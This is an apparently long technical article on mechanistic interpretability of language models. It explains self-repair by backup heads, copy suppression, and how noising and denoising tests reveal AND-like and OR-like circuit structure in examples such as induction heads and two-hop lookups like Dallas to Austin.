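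One experiment tests the role of x, the input that A and B share, in the formula B = x AND NOT A. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) gave the backups the same stream that the name movers read, which has the same effect as skipping everything between the two. The backups began to copy names, so they respond to the same signal as the name movers, and something in between normally stops them. Rushing and Nanda also observed the backups copying names on ordinary text with all heads intact, so "backup" describes their role on one task, and they may be the main heads elsewhere.

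The second experiment concerns NOT A and complicates the formula. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studied retrieval heads (A), which fetch information from earlier in the text, in the language model Pythia-410M. Completely removing these heads increased the contribution of selected backup heads. Removing their output only from the backups' direct input left the backups' contribution about the same or slightly lower. So in this model, losing A's direct input is not enough to make the backups contribute more. The signal apparently reaches them through other components that A affects.

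### The other ways a model makes up for a removed head

Backup heads account for only part of self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, July 2023) was the first study of self-repair in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They resample-ablated one attention layer at a time and compared how much each later layer directly added to the logit of the model's top answer before and after the ablation.

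McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers, ablation lowered the top answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation also disrupts later layers that use the layer's output. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. For ablations of middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

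The proportion matters for anyone who ranks components by ablation. Suppose a head writes 3 logits in favour of the right answer and later components make up for 70 percent of the loss. Ablating the head then lowers the logit by only

3 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.9.

In the ranking, this head would come below one that writes a single logit and has nothing to compensate for it. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the gap between the two measurements:

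self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect = −0.9 − (−3) = 2.1.

The formula gives the amount of compensation but not its cause. Two very different arrangements fit the example:

| | Head writes | Later component, before | Later component, after | Total before | Total after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A backup takes over | 3 | 0 | 2.1 | 3 | 2.1 |
| A suppressor lets go | 3 | −2.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

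The model has a partial replacement for the head in the first case but none in the second. In the second case, the later component was cancelling 70 percent of what the head wrote, so the head's net contribution was 0.9 from the start, and ablation measures that correctly. Rushing and Nanda call this case anti-erasure, because removing the head's contribution also stops the later component from erasing it.

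Denoising, which puts the head's clean output into a corrupted run, can in principle distinguish a backup from a suppressor that always cancels 70 percent of what it receives. The backup has no input in the corrupted run, so it stays inactive and the logit rises by 3. The interaction term is then 0.9 − 3 = −2.1, which is OR-like and equal in size to the self-repair. The suppressor still cancels 70 percent in the corrupted run, so the logit rises by only 0.9. This matches the noising effect, so the interaction term is 0.

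McGrath and colleagues found that the two mechanisms dominate at different depths. When they ablated earlier layers, changes in later attention layers accounted for most of the response. When they ablated layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from MLPs that had stopped erasing. Compensation also tracked the direct effect most closely at that layer, where a linear fit explained 92 percent of the variance, so the most predictable compensation in the study came mostly from the loss of erasure rather than from backups.

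Wang and colleagues had guessed that models compensate because they are trained with dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so might favor networks with backups. McGrath and colleagues ruled this explanation out by finding the effect in a model trained without dropout. They conjecture instead that training may occasionally break components by accident, which would favor robustness in the same way.

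### Copy suppression

In October 2023, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues explained in *Copy Suppression* how head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, works. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. For instance, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. This usually improves the model's predictions, but on the indirect-object task it lowers the logit of the right answer. McDougall and colleagues estimate that copy suppression accounts for 77 percent of the head's effect on ordinary text.

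If the name movers stop predicting "Mary", head 10.7 has nothing to suppress. To measure how much this contributes to self-repair, McDougall and colleagues recorded each later head's contribution to the margin before and after ablating the name movers, then divided each head's increase by the total increase. The two negative heads accounted for 39 percent of the total, and the backup heads supplied much of the rest through a different kind of mechanism. So even on the task where researchers first found backup heads, more than a third of the apparent takeover comes from heads that stop opposing the answer.

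This also affects how to read the strongly OR-like result for head 9.9 in the previous section, where Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a much larger effect from denoising than from noising. A suppressor that cancelled a fixed share of the head's contribution could not produce this gap, but a copy suppressor might. If head 9.9 writes "Mary" into a corrupted run about three other people, head 10.7 has no earlier "Mary" to attend to, so the suppression should fail and let the full contribution reach the output. In the clean run the suppression works, so noising head 9.9 also removes the suppression, which offsets part of the lost contribution. Part of the negative interaction could therefore come from suppression that depends on the prompt, even with no backup name mover involved. Freezing the negative heads and the backups separately during both tests would show how much each contributes.

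### Normalisation and the variation between tokens

Rushing and Nanda extended the work in February 2024 from narrow tasks to general text and from whole layers to single heads. They measured self-repair in several model families, in most cases on a million tokens, and focused on the 2 percent of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied so much between tokens for the same head that an average of 70 percent would be a poor guide to any one prompt. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so that ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

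Some of the repair involved no other head or neuron. Before computing the logits, a transformer applies LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a scale factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that points in the same direction as the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains gets larger. If nothing else responds, then

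change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 3 of it, and S/S′ is 1.05. The logit changes by 0.05 × 15 − 1.05 × 3 = −2.4 instead of −3, which counts as 0.6 logits of self-repair. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91 percent of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and 100 percent under zero ablation.

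Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect compensates for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, after limiting each token's value to between 0 and 100 percent. They also describe the figure as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the example with 3 logits and 70 percent compensation, 30 percent of the direct effect is 0.9 logits, while 30 percent of the self-repair is 0.63 logits. Rushing and Nanda treat the estimate as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measure of its size.

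The effect should be much smaller for a margin than for a single logit, because the first term of the formula scales whatever quantity the researcher measures, and 5 percent of a margin of 3.56 is only 0.18. This agrees with the results of Gong and colleagues. When they fixed the normalisation, the documented backups kept about 80 percent of their growth, and the method distinguished them from other heads better than before.

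Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the repair to small sets of MLP neurons, many of which were anti-erasure neurons. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. The neurons changed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16 percent of tokens, so a researcher can't list that head's backups once and then ablate them along with it.

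They offer a tentative explanation of why models have backups. Perhaps many heads can perform a given step, and the first to receive the signal performs the step and marks it as done. If that head is missing, the signal remains and a later head responds. This is close to B = x AND NOT A, and the experiment in which the backups received the name movers' input supports it. But Rushing and Nanda note that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have replacements.

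### Whether damage switches the response on

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that, despite their name, backup components do not switch on when another component fails. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Rather than remove these core neurons, they changed each neuron's value in steps from its value on a true statement to its value on the matching false one, or the reverse. At each step they measured the contribution of later components.

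Ahmad and colleagues found that the contributions of later components changed nearly linearly with the setting of the core neurons. A component that responds only to a failure should instead stay at its resting level until the signal drops below some point. Lines fitted to three settings of the core neurons predicted the contributions at settings in between, explaining 65 to 91 percent of the variance depending on the model. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these worked against the core neurons. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed such a line, and all seven worked against the signal. They conclude that ablation releases opposition that is already there.

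This is consistent with the formula for an ideal backup, B = x(1 − A). With x fixed at 1, B is a straight line in A with a slope of −1, and its output at A = 1 is still 0. A component can therefore have a fixed response to the main head and contribute nothing as long as that head works. The lines are evidence against a threshold, but they don't show that the backup was contributing all along, as a second active head would.

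The lines also don't settle whether there are thresholds, because Ahmad and colleagues fitted them to averages over hundreds of prompts. If a component switched on sharply, but at a different level on each prompt, the average could still rise gradually. Three of the ten heads in GPT-2 small didn't follow the rule, and outside that model the evidence comes from a single true-or-false task. But the gradual pattern also appears in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, where removing ten retrieval heads one at a time steadily increased the backup response, while copy suppression fell almost to zero by the tenth removal.

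### Layers that reverse each other in ordinary runs

Undamaged models also show a counterpart to compensation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, September 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), what each layer added tended to partly oppose what the layer just before it had added, with an average similarity of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. Layers further apart showed no such opposition. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't have the pattern.

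An average cosine of −0.2 is far from chance in 4,096 dimensions, but it describes a small part of what a layer writes. The squared cosine is the share of a vector's squared length that lies along the other vector, so that share is 4 percent at −0.2 and 16 percent at −0.4. Patrawala and colleagues also found that the reversal is selective. They approximated each layer's response to small changes in its input and looked at the directions in which the previous layer had written most. The response was near −1 in some directions, where the next layer removes the whole change, and near +0.5 in others, where it adds to the change.

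In one of the OLMo models, the pattern was missing after 5 percent of training, had begun to appear by 21 percent, and became stronger after that. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they didn't test this.

To check that the second layer responds to the first, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's output as the second layer received it. Doubling the output made the second layer oppose it more, reducing it weakened the opposition, and the relationship was nearly linear. When they removed the output completely, the second layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, which looks like a backup taking over. They caution that complete removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the response may be unrelated to the reversal they see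 in ordinary runs.

The reversal is evidence of cancellation rather than redundancy. If a direction has a response of −1, the second layer subtracts the vector that the first layer writes. Noising that vector leaves the final sum unchanged because the subtraction disappears too. Denoising it also changes nothing, provided the second layer responds the same way in the corrupted run as in the clean one. The vector is then neither necessary nor sufficient for whatever the final sum determines, just like an ideal backup, but here no other component could supply it. A small ablation effect in one of these models may therefore mean that the next layer would have removed the contribution anyway.

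The reversal also cannot explain the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2, which is one of the two model families without it. Patrawala and colleagues think dropout may be the reason, because Phi, the other family without the reversal, also uses dropout. They measured the directions in which layers write, not whether a model still gives the same answer when a layer is removed, so their results don't show how much redundancy the other five families have.

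## Multi-step lookups as an AND gate

If a model answers a question by looking up one fact and then using it to look up another, the answer fails when either lookup fails. Each step is therefore individually necessary, like each input to an AND gate. Heimersheim and Nanda give "serial-dependent components", such as a later attention head that relies on an earlier one, as the real-world counterpart of their AND circuit. For a plain series of steps, this comparison holds for necessity but not for sufficiency.

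### Why a plain chain passes both tests

Suppose component A reads the prompt, component B reads only A, and the output depends only on B. Let a be A's clean output and a′ its corrupted output. If B computes the function g and the later layers compute h, the clean run produces h(g(a)) and the corrupted run produces h(g(a′)).

| Patch | Value that B passes on | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A noised | g(a′), recomputed | h(g(a′)), as in the corrupted run |
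| B noised | g(a′), stored | h(g(a′)), as in the corrupted run |
| A denoised | g(a), recomputed | h(g(a)), as in the clean run |
| B denoised | g(a), stored | h(g(a)), as in the clean run |

Denoising A restores the clean output because B runs again on A's clean output. Denoising B also works, because B's stored value already contains whatever A contributed in the clean run, so the corrupted A no longer matters. Each component is individually necessary and sufficient. This holds for any g and h, including nonlinear ones, and for any number of steps.

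In the interaction formula δAᵀ H δB, δB is the change in whatever bypasses A. Nothing bypasses A in a pure chain, so δB is zero and the two tests agree.

In a conjunction, A and B instead read different parts of the prompt, and a later component C needs both. Ablation alone makes both a chain and a conjunction look like an AND gate, because noising A, B or both breaks the behaviour in either structure. Isolating A doesn't help, since keeping A while ablating B is the same as removing B. Restoring one component in the corrupted run does distinguish them, because it recovers the behaviour in the chain but not in the conjunction.

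Real lookup chains usually run alongside other inputs or routes, which the necessity and sufficiency tests help identify. If a step is necessary but not sufficient, a later step probably needs another input that is also corrupted. If a step is sufficient but not necessary, another route probably carries the same information.

### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda's made-up circuit contains both a chain and a conjunction. The chain runs from "Nobel" through the copying head to the neuron. "Peace" joins the chain at the neuron, so the conjunction occurs there.

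Besides replacing both words, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest replacing only "Nobel" or only "Peace" with a random word, to find out which component depends on which input. Working through them gives these results:

| Component | Both words replaced | Only "Nobel" replaced | Only "Peace" replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding of "Nobel" | necessary | necessary and sufficient | neither |
| Copying head | necessary | necessary and sufficient | neither |
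| Embedding of "Peace" | necessary | neither | necessary and sufficient |
| Neuron | necessary and sufficient | necessary and sufficient | necessary and sufficient |

The AND gate is visible only when the corrupted prompt changes both of its inputs. If only "Nobel" changes, "Peace" is already present when the researcher restores the head, so the neuron has both inputs and the circuit behaves like a chain. "Peace" fails both tests because it is the same in both runs, even though the model can't produce "Prize" without it.

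The same circuit shows why restoration can succeed with only part of a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda consider patching single connections rather than whole components. Restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron together brings back "Prize". But if a researcher starts from the clean run and noises everything else, the connection from the head to the neuron must stay clean as well as those two. The restoration test doesn't need to patch this third connection because the head recomputes its clean output from the restored "Nobel" input and passes it to the neuron.

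Heimersheim and Nanda call the restored part a cross-section of the circuit. Every path that carries the difference between the two prompts to the output must pass through it. The neuron alone is one cross-section, the head and "Peace" together are another, and the two words together are a third.

For parallel components, breaking sets and sufficient sets can be derived from each other, but that fails here. Each of the four components is a breaking set by itself, so by the hitting-set rule a sufficient set must contain all four. That is correct for isolation, where the whole circuit has to remain intact, but restoration needs only the neuron. The gap between the two tests grows as chains get longer. If two chains of three components each feed an AND gate, noising any of the six components breaks the behaviour, while restoring one from each chain recovers it. There are nine such pairs, and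 none includes the whole circuit.

### Induction as a match between two tokens

Induction heads are a real example of a mechanism that needs two inputs together. Suppose a text contains "green tea" and later "green" again. An induction head predicts "tea" by finding the earlier "green" and copying what came after it.

An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each earlier position, and the dot product of query and key is the attention score. The head then copies information, called the value, mainly from the positions with the highest scores. The induction head has to attend to "tea", but the word "tea" contains no information about "green". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) explains that the key must therefore carry information about the preceding token, while the attended token itself is almost irrelevant to the match. An earlier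 head, the previous-token head, supplies that information by copying each token's identity one position forward.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* divides the computation into five steps:

1. The previous-token head attends to the token before.
2. It copies that token into the current position's residual stream.
3. The induction head reads its query, key and value from the right parts of the stream.
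4. It matches the query to the key.
5. It copies the value to the output.

The query comes from the current token and the key from the previous-token head, so they can change separately. Let q and k be their clean values and q′ and k′ their corrupted ones. The interaction term for the attention score is

q·k − q·k′ − q′·k + q′·k′ = (q − q′)·(k − k′).

It is zero if either vector is the same in both runs. As a patching example, suppose the dot product is 1 when the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise, and the clean text is "green tea … green".

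| Corrupted text | Interaction | What restores the match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "black tea … green" | 0 | the key alone |
| "green tea … black" | 0 | the query alone |
| "black tea … white" | 1 | only the key and the query together |
| "black tea … black" | 2 | nothing to restore, since the match is intact |

The third text produces an AND gate. The fourth shows that the underlying operation is a test of equality, because the circuit would still predict "tea" when both tokens are wrong but match. This also means the fourth text can't serve as a corrupted prompt. So whether the previous-token head is sufficient depends on which of the two colour words the researcher changed.

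The word "tea" is the same in every row, so the copying step always has the input it needs. Replacing "tea" too would add a third required input. Restoring the induction head's output works in any of these cases, as restoring the neuron's output does in the "Nobel Peace" circuit. Barez and colleagues state that an induction head alone is not sufficient, while the circuit it forms with previous-token heads is sufficient in a small two-layer model. Their statement is compatible with this result because they are describing which parts can carry out induction from scratch, which is closer to isolation.

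Some models implement the same behaviour differently. According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, an earlier head in GPT-2 attends to previous copies of the current token and copies their position into the current token's stream. The induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends there. In an idealised version of this circuit, restoring the earlier head's output alone should bring back "tea" even in "black tea … white", because that output already contains the location and the keys hold only positions, which haven't changed. The earlier head is then part of a chain, and the conjunction happens inside that head, which has to match the two occurrences of "green".

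Evidence from the indirect-object circuit also suggests that AND gates join separate pieces of information. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* extracted the circuit's AND gates and looked up what each component does. The connections that met at an AND gate almost always came from components with different functions. OR gates typically joined functions in nearby layers.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

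Two-hop questions are the most studied multi-step lookups in language models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., March 2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A model could look up Texas and then its capital, or it could have memorised that texts about Dallas and capitals tend to mention Austin.

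They replaced the model's MLP layers with a more interpretable approximation made of 30 million features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable concept. They then traced how the active features influenced each other and the answer. The result was two chains that meet:

- Features for Dallas, with some help from features for the word "state", activate features for Texas.
- Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general.
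- The Texas features and the "say a capital" features together promote "Austin".

Because the approximation may differ from the model, Lindsey and colleagues tested this account in the original model by setting groups of features to minus two times their normal activity. Inhibiting the Dallas features suppressed the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals, mainly Albany (34 percent) and Sacramento (33 percent). Inhibiting the "say a capital" features instead led to answers that weren't capitals. Four of the five inhibitions displaced Austin as the most likely answer; the exception was apparently the inhibition of the "state" features. We would expect these results from an AND gate in which each remaining input still restricts the answer in its own way.

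They also replaced the Texas features with those for other places, which they took from matching prompts such as one about Oakland. In each case they set the Texas features to minus two times their normal activity and the new features to a positive multiple of theirs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports these results:

| Replacement for Texas | Multiple | New answer | Probability |
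| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

Changing the state features alone is sufficient here because the request for a capital is the same in both prompts. As in the "Nobel Peace" circuit with only one word replaced, the AND gate is present, but the test changes only one of its inputs. A swap between two cities also tests both necessity and sufficiency. With Dallas as the clean prompt, the swap shows that the model no longer outputs "Austin" without the Texas features. With Oakland as the clean prompt, it shows that the California features can restore "Sacramento" in a run that began with Dallas.

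The tracing also revealed a direct connection from the Dallas features to those that promote "Austin". The structure is therefore closer to

Austin = (Texas AND capital) OR shortcut from Dallas.

If the shortcut were strong enough, the Texas features would be sufficient without being necessary. The swaps don't show whether it is that strong, even though the model answered "Sacramento" while the Dallas features were still active. Suppose the Texas route adds 3 to Austin's lead over its closest rival, the shortcut adds 2, and everything else subtracts 1. With the Texas features at zero, the lead is 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, so the model still answers "Austin". With them at minus two times their normal activity, the lead is −6 + 2 − 1 = −5, so the model gives a different answer. Setting the Texas features to their value on an unrelated prompt would be a fairer test of necessity.

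Another reason for caution is that Lindsey and colleagues present their examples as cases where the method worked. They estimate that it gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their interventions also hold features fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects on other features are guaranteed to match the traced graph. They regard the effects on the model's answers as better evidence.

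### The same question in other models

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar structure in the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without training a replacement for its MLP layers. For the Dallas question, they traced 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found. Multiplying a group's activity by a chosen factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

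Arora and colleagues varied the activity of a single "say a capital" neuron between zero and twice its normal level. In most of the 50 questions they tested, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The state is the result of the first lookup, so this is as expected if the model keeps that result but loses the request for a capital.

Arora and colleagues did not measure sufficiency on these questions. They did test circuits by isolating them and by removing them, but the task was choosing between singular and plural verbs. About 200 neurons scored almost perfectly on both tests. A circuit for verb agreement may not have to combine two lookups, so we can't infer from this result how the Texas neurons would score on a test of sufficiency.

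In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) test the chain more directly in Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model from Google. They ran the Dallas question and copied in single residual-stream vectors from the same question about Oakland. "Dallas" is the second-to-last token, so the two runs differ only in the vectors for the city and the final word "is". At each layer, these two vectors form a complete cross-section.

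Copying the city's vector changed the answer at every layer up to 24 and at none from 25 on. Copying the final word's vector changed it only from layer 25 on. Each copy was guaranteed to work at one end, since copying the city's vector before the first layer amounts to changing the word, and copying the final word's vector after the last layer amounts to changing the answer. The sharp switch in between is more informative. At each layer one vector was enough and the other had no effect, so the lookup behaves like a chain that moves from one token to the next.

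Zahedi and colleagues also edited only the part of the city's vector that represents the state. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change at one layer affects the words the model favours at the output. They removed the vector's component along the lens's direction for the old state and added four times as much along the direction for a new one. The edit produced the new state's capital in 92 percent of 40 pairs. For cities outside the United States, changing the country worked in 98 percent of pairs. Replacing the city's own direction worked less often, in 65 percent of the state pairs and 85 percent of the country pairs. So the model seems to use the state or country stored at the city token, rather than going straight from the city's name to the capital.

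However, such a large edit doesn't rule out a shortcut. For 77 percent of the foreign cities, the capital became readable at the final word no later than the country did, which is the pattern Zahedi and colleagues say a memorised association would produce. Adding a country direction at four times its original strength might overpower such an association. The sample is also selective, because they kept only the questions the model answered correctly, 25 of 46 for American cities and 30 of 51 for foreign ones. In most of its errors, the model gave the intermediate answer, the state or country, instead of the capital.

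"Texas" also becomes readable at the final word, but swapping it there for another state produced that state's capital in at most 8 percent of American pairs. On the Dallas question, the model output "California" instead. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the state at the city token and doesn't use the copy at the final word. But their experiments also show that, in late layers, adding a word's direction at the final position tends to make the model output that word. The edit may therefore have produced "California" as an answer before the model could use it for a second lookup. Also, at layer 25 the city's vector no longer affects the answer, but "Austin" isn't yet readable with the lens at the final word. Either the capital is already there in a form the lens doesn't detect, or the model still needs the state there.

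### What else the second lookup needs

The questions in these city swaps all ask for a capital. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) also varied the requested attribute. It transferred information between, for example, a question about the capital of a city's country and one about the calling code of a university's country. It identified one set of attention heads that determine the country, called the bridge entity because it links the two facts, and other heads whose outputs depend on whether the question asks for a capital or a calling code. Transferring the bridge heads' output, scaled by a constant, made the alternative answer the model's top choice about 60 percent of the time. The country and the requested attribute thus seem to be separate inputs that combine later.

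Having the right bridge entity doesn't guarantee that the second lookup works. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions such as where the author of a given work died. The model could name the authors when asked directly. When the paper replaced the model's internal state for "the person who wrote" the work with the state it has after reading the author's name, accuracy rose from 27 to 39 percent. This restoration test of the first lookup repaired only a minority of the failures, so the rest must have another cause, such as a missing second fact or trouble retrieving it in this context.

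The second step of a chain must also be able to use the format of the first step's output. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this by replacing the representation of a bridge entity with a representation of the same entity from a different question. During training, it tracked how often the model still answered correctly after this swap, and concluded that two-hop reasoning generalises as these representations gradually become alike. If they differ, a model can know both facts and still fail to connect them. A denoising experiment that always takes its stored value from a successful two-hop run would miss this problem, because that value is already in a format the second step can use.

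It is also unclear how strictly the steps follow one another. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) trained models on questions with up to four hops and concluded that the models look up the bridge entities layer by layer. Changing an early entity normally changes all the later ones, which makes it hard to measure one hop at a time. The paper therefore used corrupted questions in which only the entity at one hop differed.

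*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) disputes that this kind of strict sequence explains multi-hop answers in large language models. It proposes that early layers recall several related entities, possibly including the final answer, and that later layers select among them. Both accounts can explain why multi-hop answers improve under back-patching, in which researchers copy a vector from a late layer into an earlier one of the same run. In a strict chain, back-patching could help because the first lookup may otherwise finish too late for the layers that perform the second. The paper instead attributes the improvement to better early recall of the later entities. Recall and selection would also let several sources support an answer at once, so individual entities might be neither necessary nor sufficient. The next section covers an exhaustive test of component subsets on two-hop questions, which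 can reveal such combinations.

### A head that needs the heads before it

In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) looked for dependence between steps by assembling a circuit one attention head at a time. They trained a small transformer to decide whether a jet, a spray of particles produced by a particle collision, came from a top quark or from a lighter quark or gluon. The model has 16 attention heads in four layers, followed by two layers that combine the particles' information into a decision.

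Rai and Ganguly identified a circuit of six heads and zeroed all the others. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random top-quark jet above a random other jet. L0H1 (layer 0, head 1), which they call the primary source, reached 0.868 alone. Adding three more heads raised this slowly to 0.909. Then L1H3, in the next layer, raised it to 0.947, and the sixth head brought it to 0.953. The intact model scored 0.979.

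Rai and Ganguly interpret the 3.8-point jump as evidence that L1H3 is a relay, which helps only once the heads before it are in place. That is plausible, but the jump alone doesn't establish it, because they added the heads in a single order and did not report what L1H3 contributes alone or with only L0H1. If L1H3 would add 3.8 points at any stage, the same jump would appear even though L1H3 didn't depend on the other heads.

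They also cite a restoration test in which the clean output of L1H3 moved the margin away from its clean value, with a recovery of −2.48. But the margins in the clean and corrupted runs averaged 0.021 and 0.089, so the recovery formula divides by a difference of only −0.068. Restoring the head's output changed the margin by about 0.17 logits. The clean average is probably so low because it mixes both kinds of jet. Top-quark jets alone have an average margin of about 3.7. This kind of score can't show whether a head restores the model's ability to recognise top quarks.

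Their removal experiments on pairs of heads are more useful, although they need a different interpretation. Rai and Ganguly treat a pair as redundant if removing both heads does less damage than the two separate removals combined. In an OR gate it is the reverse, as with the name movers and their backups. The sum of the separate damages minus the joint damage equals the interaction term,

[f(11) − f(01)] + [f(11) − f(10)] − [f(11) − f(00)] = f(11) − f(10) − f(01) + f(00),

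so a joint effect smaller than the sum is AND-like. It can also come from a chain, where the first removal has already made the second component useless.

For pairs in the same layer, the published numbers appear to contain an error. The totals imply that removing L1H3 alone lowers the margin by about 1.50 and removing L1H0 alone lowers it by 0.74. The reported drop from removing both is 0.738, the same as for L1H0 alone. In all four same-layer pairs, the drop for the pair matches the drop for one of its heads to within rounding. This would happen if the second removal had overwritten the first, leaving only one head switched off.

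The pair L0H1 and L1H3 spans two layers and doesn't show this pattern. Removing each head separately lowers the margin by a total of 3.01, while removing both together lowers it by 2.57. The interaction term is therefore +0.44, and we would expect a positive sign if L1H3 depends on L0H1. If L1H3 depended on L0H1 completely, removing both would lower the margin by about 1.51, the same as removing L0H1 alone. Most of L1H3's contribution therefore seems independent of L0H1, and only the rest behaves like a later step in a chain.

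## When contributions add up and a threshold decides

In the jet classifier, two heads that looked like steps in a chain contributed mostly by addition. This points to a general objection to the gate account. A gate outputs yes or no, while a network adds vectors and its logits change by degrees.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives two replies to this objection. First, redundancy exists in continuous systems too. If either of two neurons can bring a third close to its maximum, removing one of them changes little. Second, researchers bring the yes-or-no distinction back when they pick a cutoff and keep only the components whose effects exceed it. But Mueller also grants much of the objection. When several causes produce the same effect in a network, their contributions usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own.

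### One sum and four thresholds

Suppose four components each add 1 to a score when clean and 0 when corrupted, and the model gives the right answer if the total reaches a threshold k. The margin is the total minus (k − ½), where the ½ prevents ties.

| Threshold | Noising one component changes the answer | Denoising one component changes the answer | The answer needs | Effect of one component on the margin |
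| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no | yes | any one (OR) | 1 |
| 2 | no | no | any two | 1 |
| 3 | no | no | any three | 1 |
| 4 | yes | no | all four (AND) | 1 |

A researcher who records only the answer finds an OR gate, an AND gate, or nothing, depending on the row, while one who records the margin finds four equal effects and no interaction in every row. The rows differ only in a constant, so the gate depends on the metric and the threshold as well as on how the components are connected.

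The same reasoning works for unequal contributions. Let the clean margin be m, the corrupted margin −c, and one component's contribution w. Noising the component changes the answer if w is greater than m, and denoising it changes the answer if w is greater than c. On the indirect-object task with swapped names, m and c are both about 3.56, so all contributions sum to about 7.12, and a component changes the answer in either test only if it supplies more than half of that total. With three unrelated names, the corrupted margin is close to zero, so denoising almost any helpful component could change the answer, while noising a component would still change it only if its contribution were above 3.56. Purely additive components can therefore look OR-like or seem to do nothing, depending on the corrupted sentence.

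Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, give an example with two components. To decide whether a number is divisible by 6, a network could add 1 if the number is even, add 1 if it is divisible by 3, and always subtract 1.5. Multiples of 6 score 0.5 and all other numbers score −0.5 or less, so the sign of the sum acts as an AND gate. Subtracting 0.5 instead would make it an OR gate.

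They argue that language models recall facts in a similar way. In Pythia-2.8B, they studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads attend to the subject and promote words associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others attend to "country" and promote many countries, whatever the subject is. A third group does both, and MLP layers promote countries in general. The subject heads promote associated words even when they are irrelevant to the question, so "basketball" gets a boost when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from. "Italy" gets the highest score because it is promoted both as a word associated with the Colosseum and as a country.

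A simplified version, in which each source adds 1 to every word it promotes, shows how much depends on the metric:

| Active sources | Italy | Rome | Spain | Italy's lead over its best rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| subject and relation | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| subject only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| relation only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the logit of "Italy", the interaction term is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so the sources are additive. For Italy's lead over its best rival, the term is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, so the sources form an AND gate. Only the subject source affects Italy minus Spain, and only the relation source affects Italy minus Rome. Chughtai and colleagues make a related criticism of work on the indirect-object task, that the Mary-minus-John margin leaves out how the model comes to predict a name in the first place.

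### Probabilities, answers and margins

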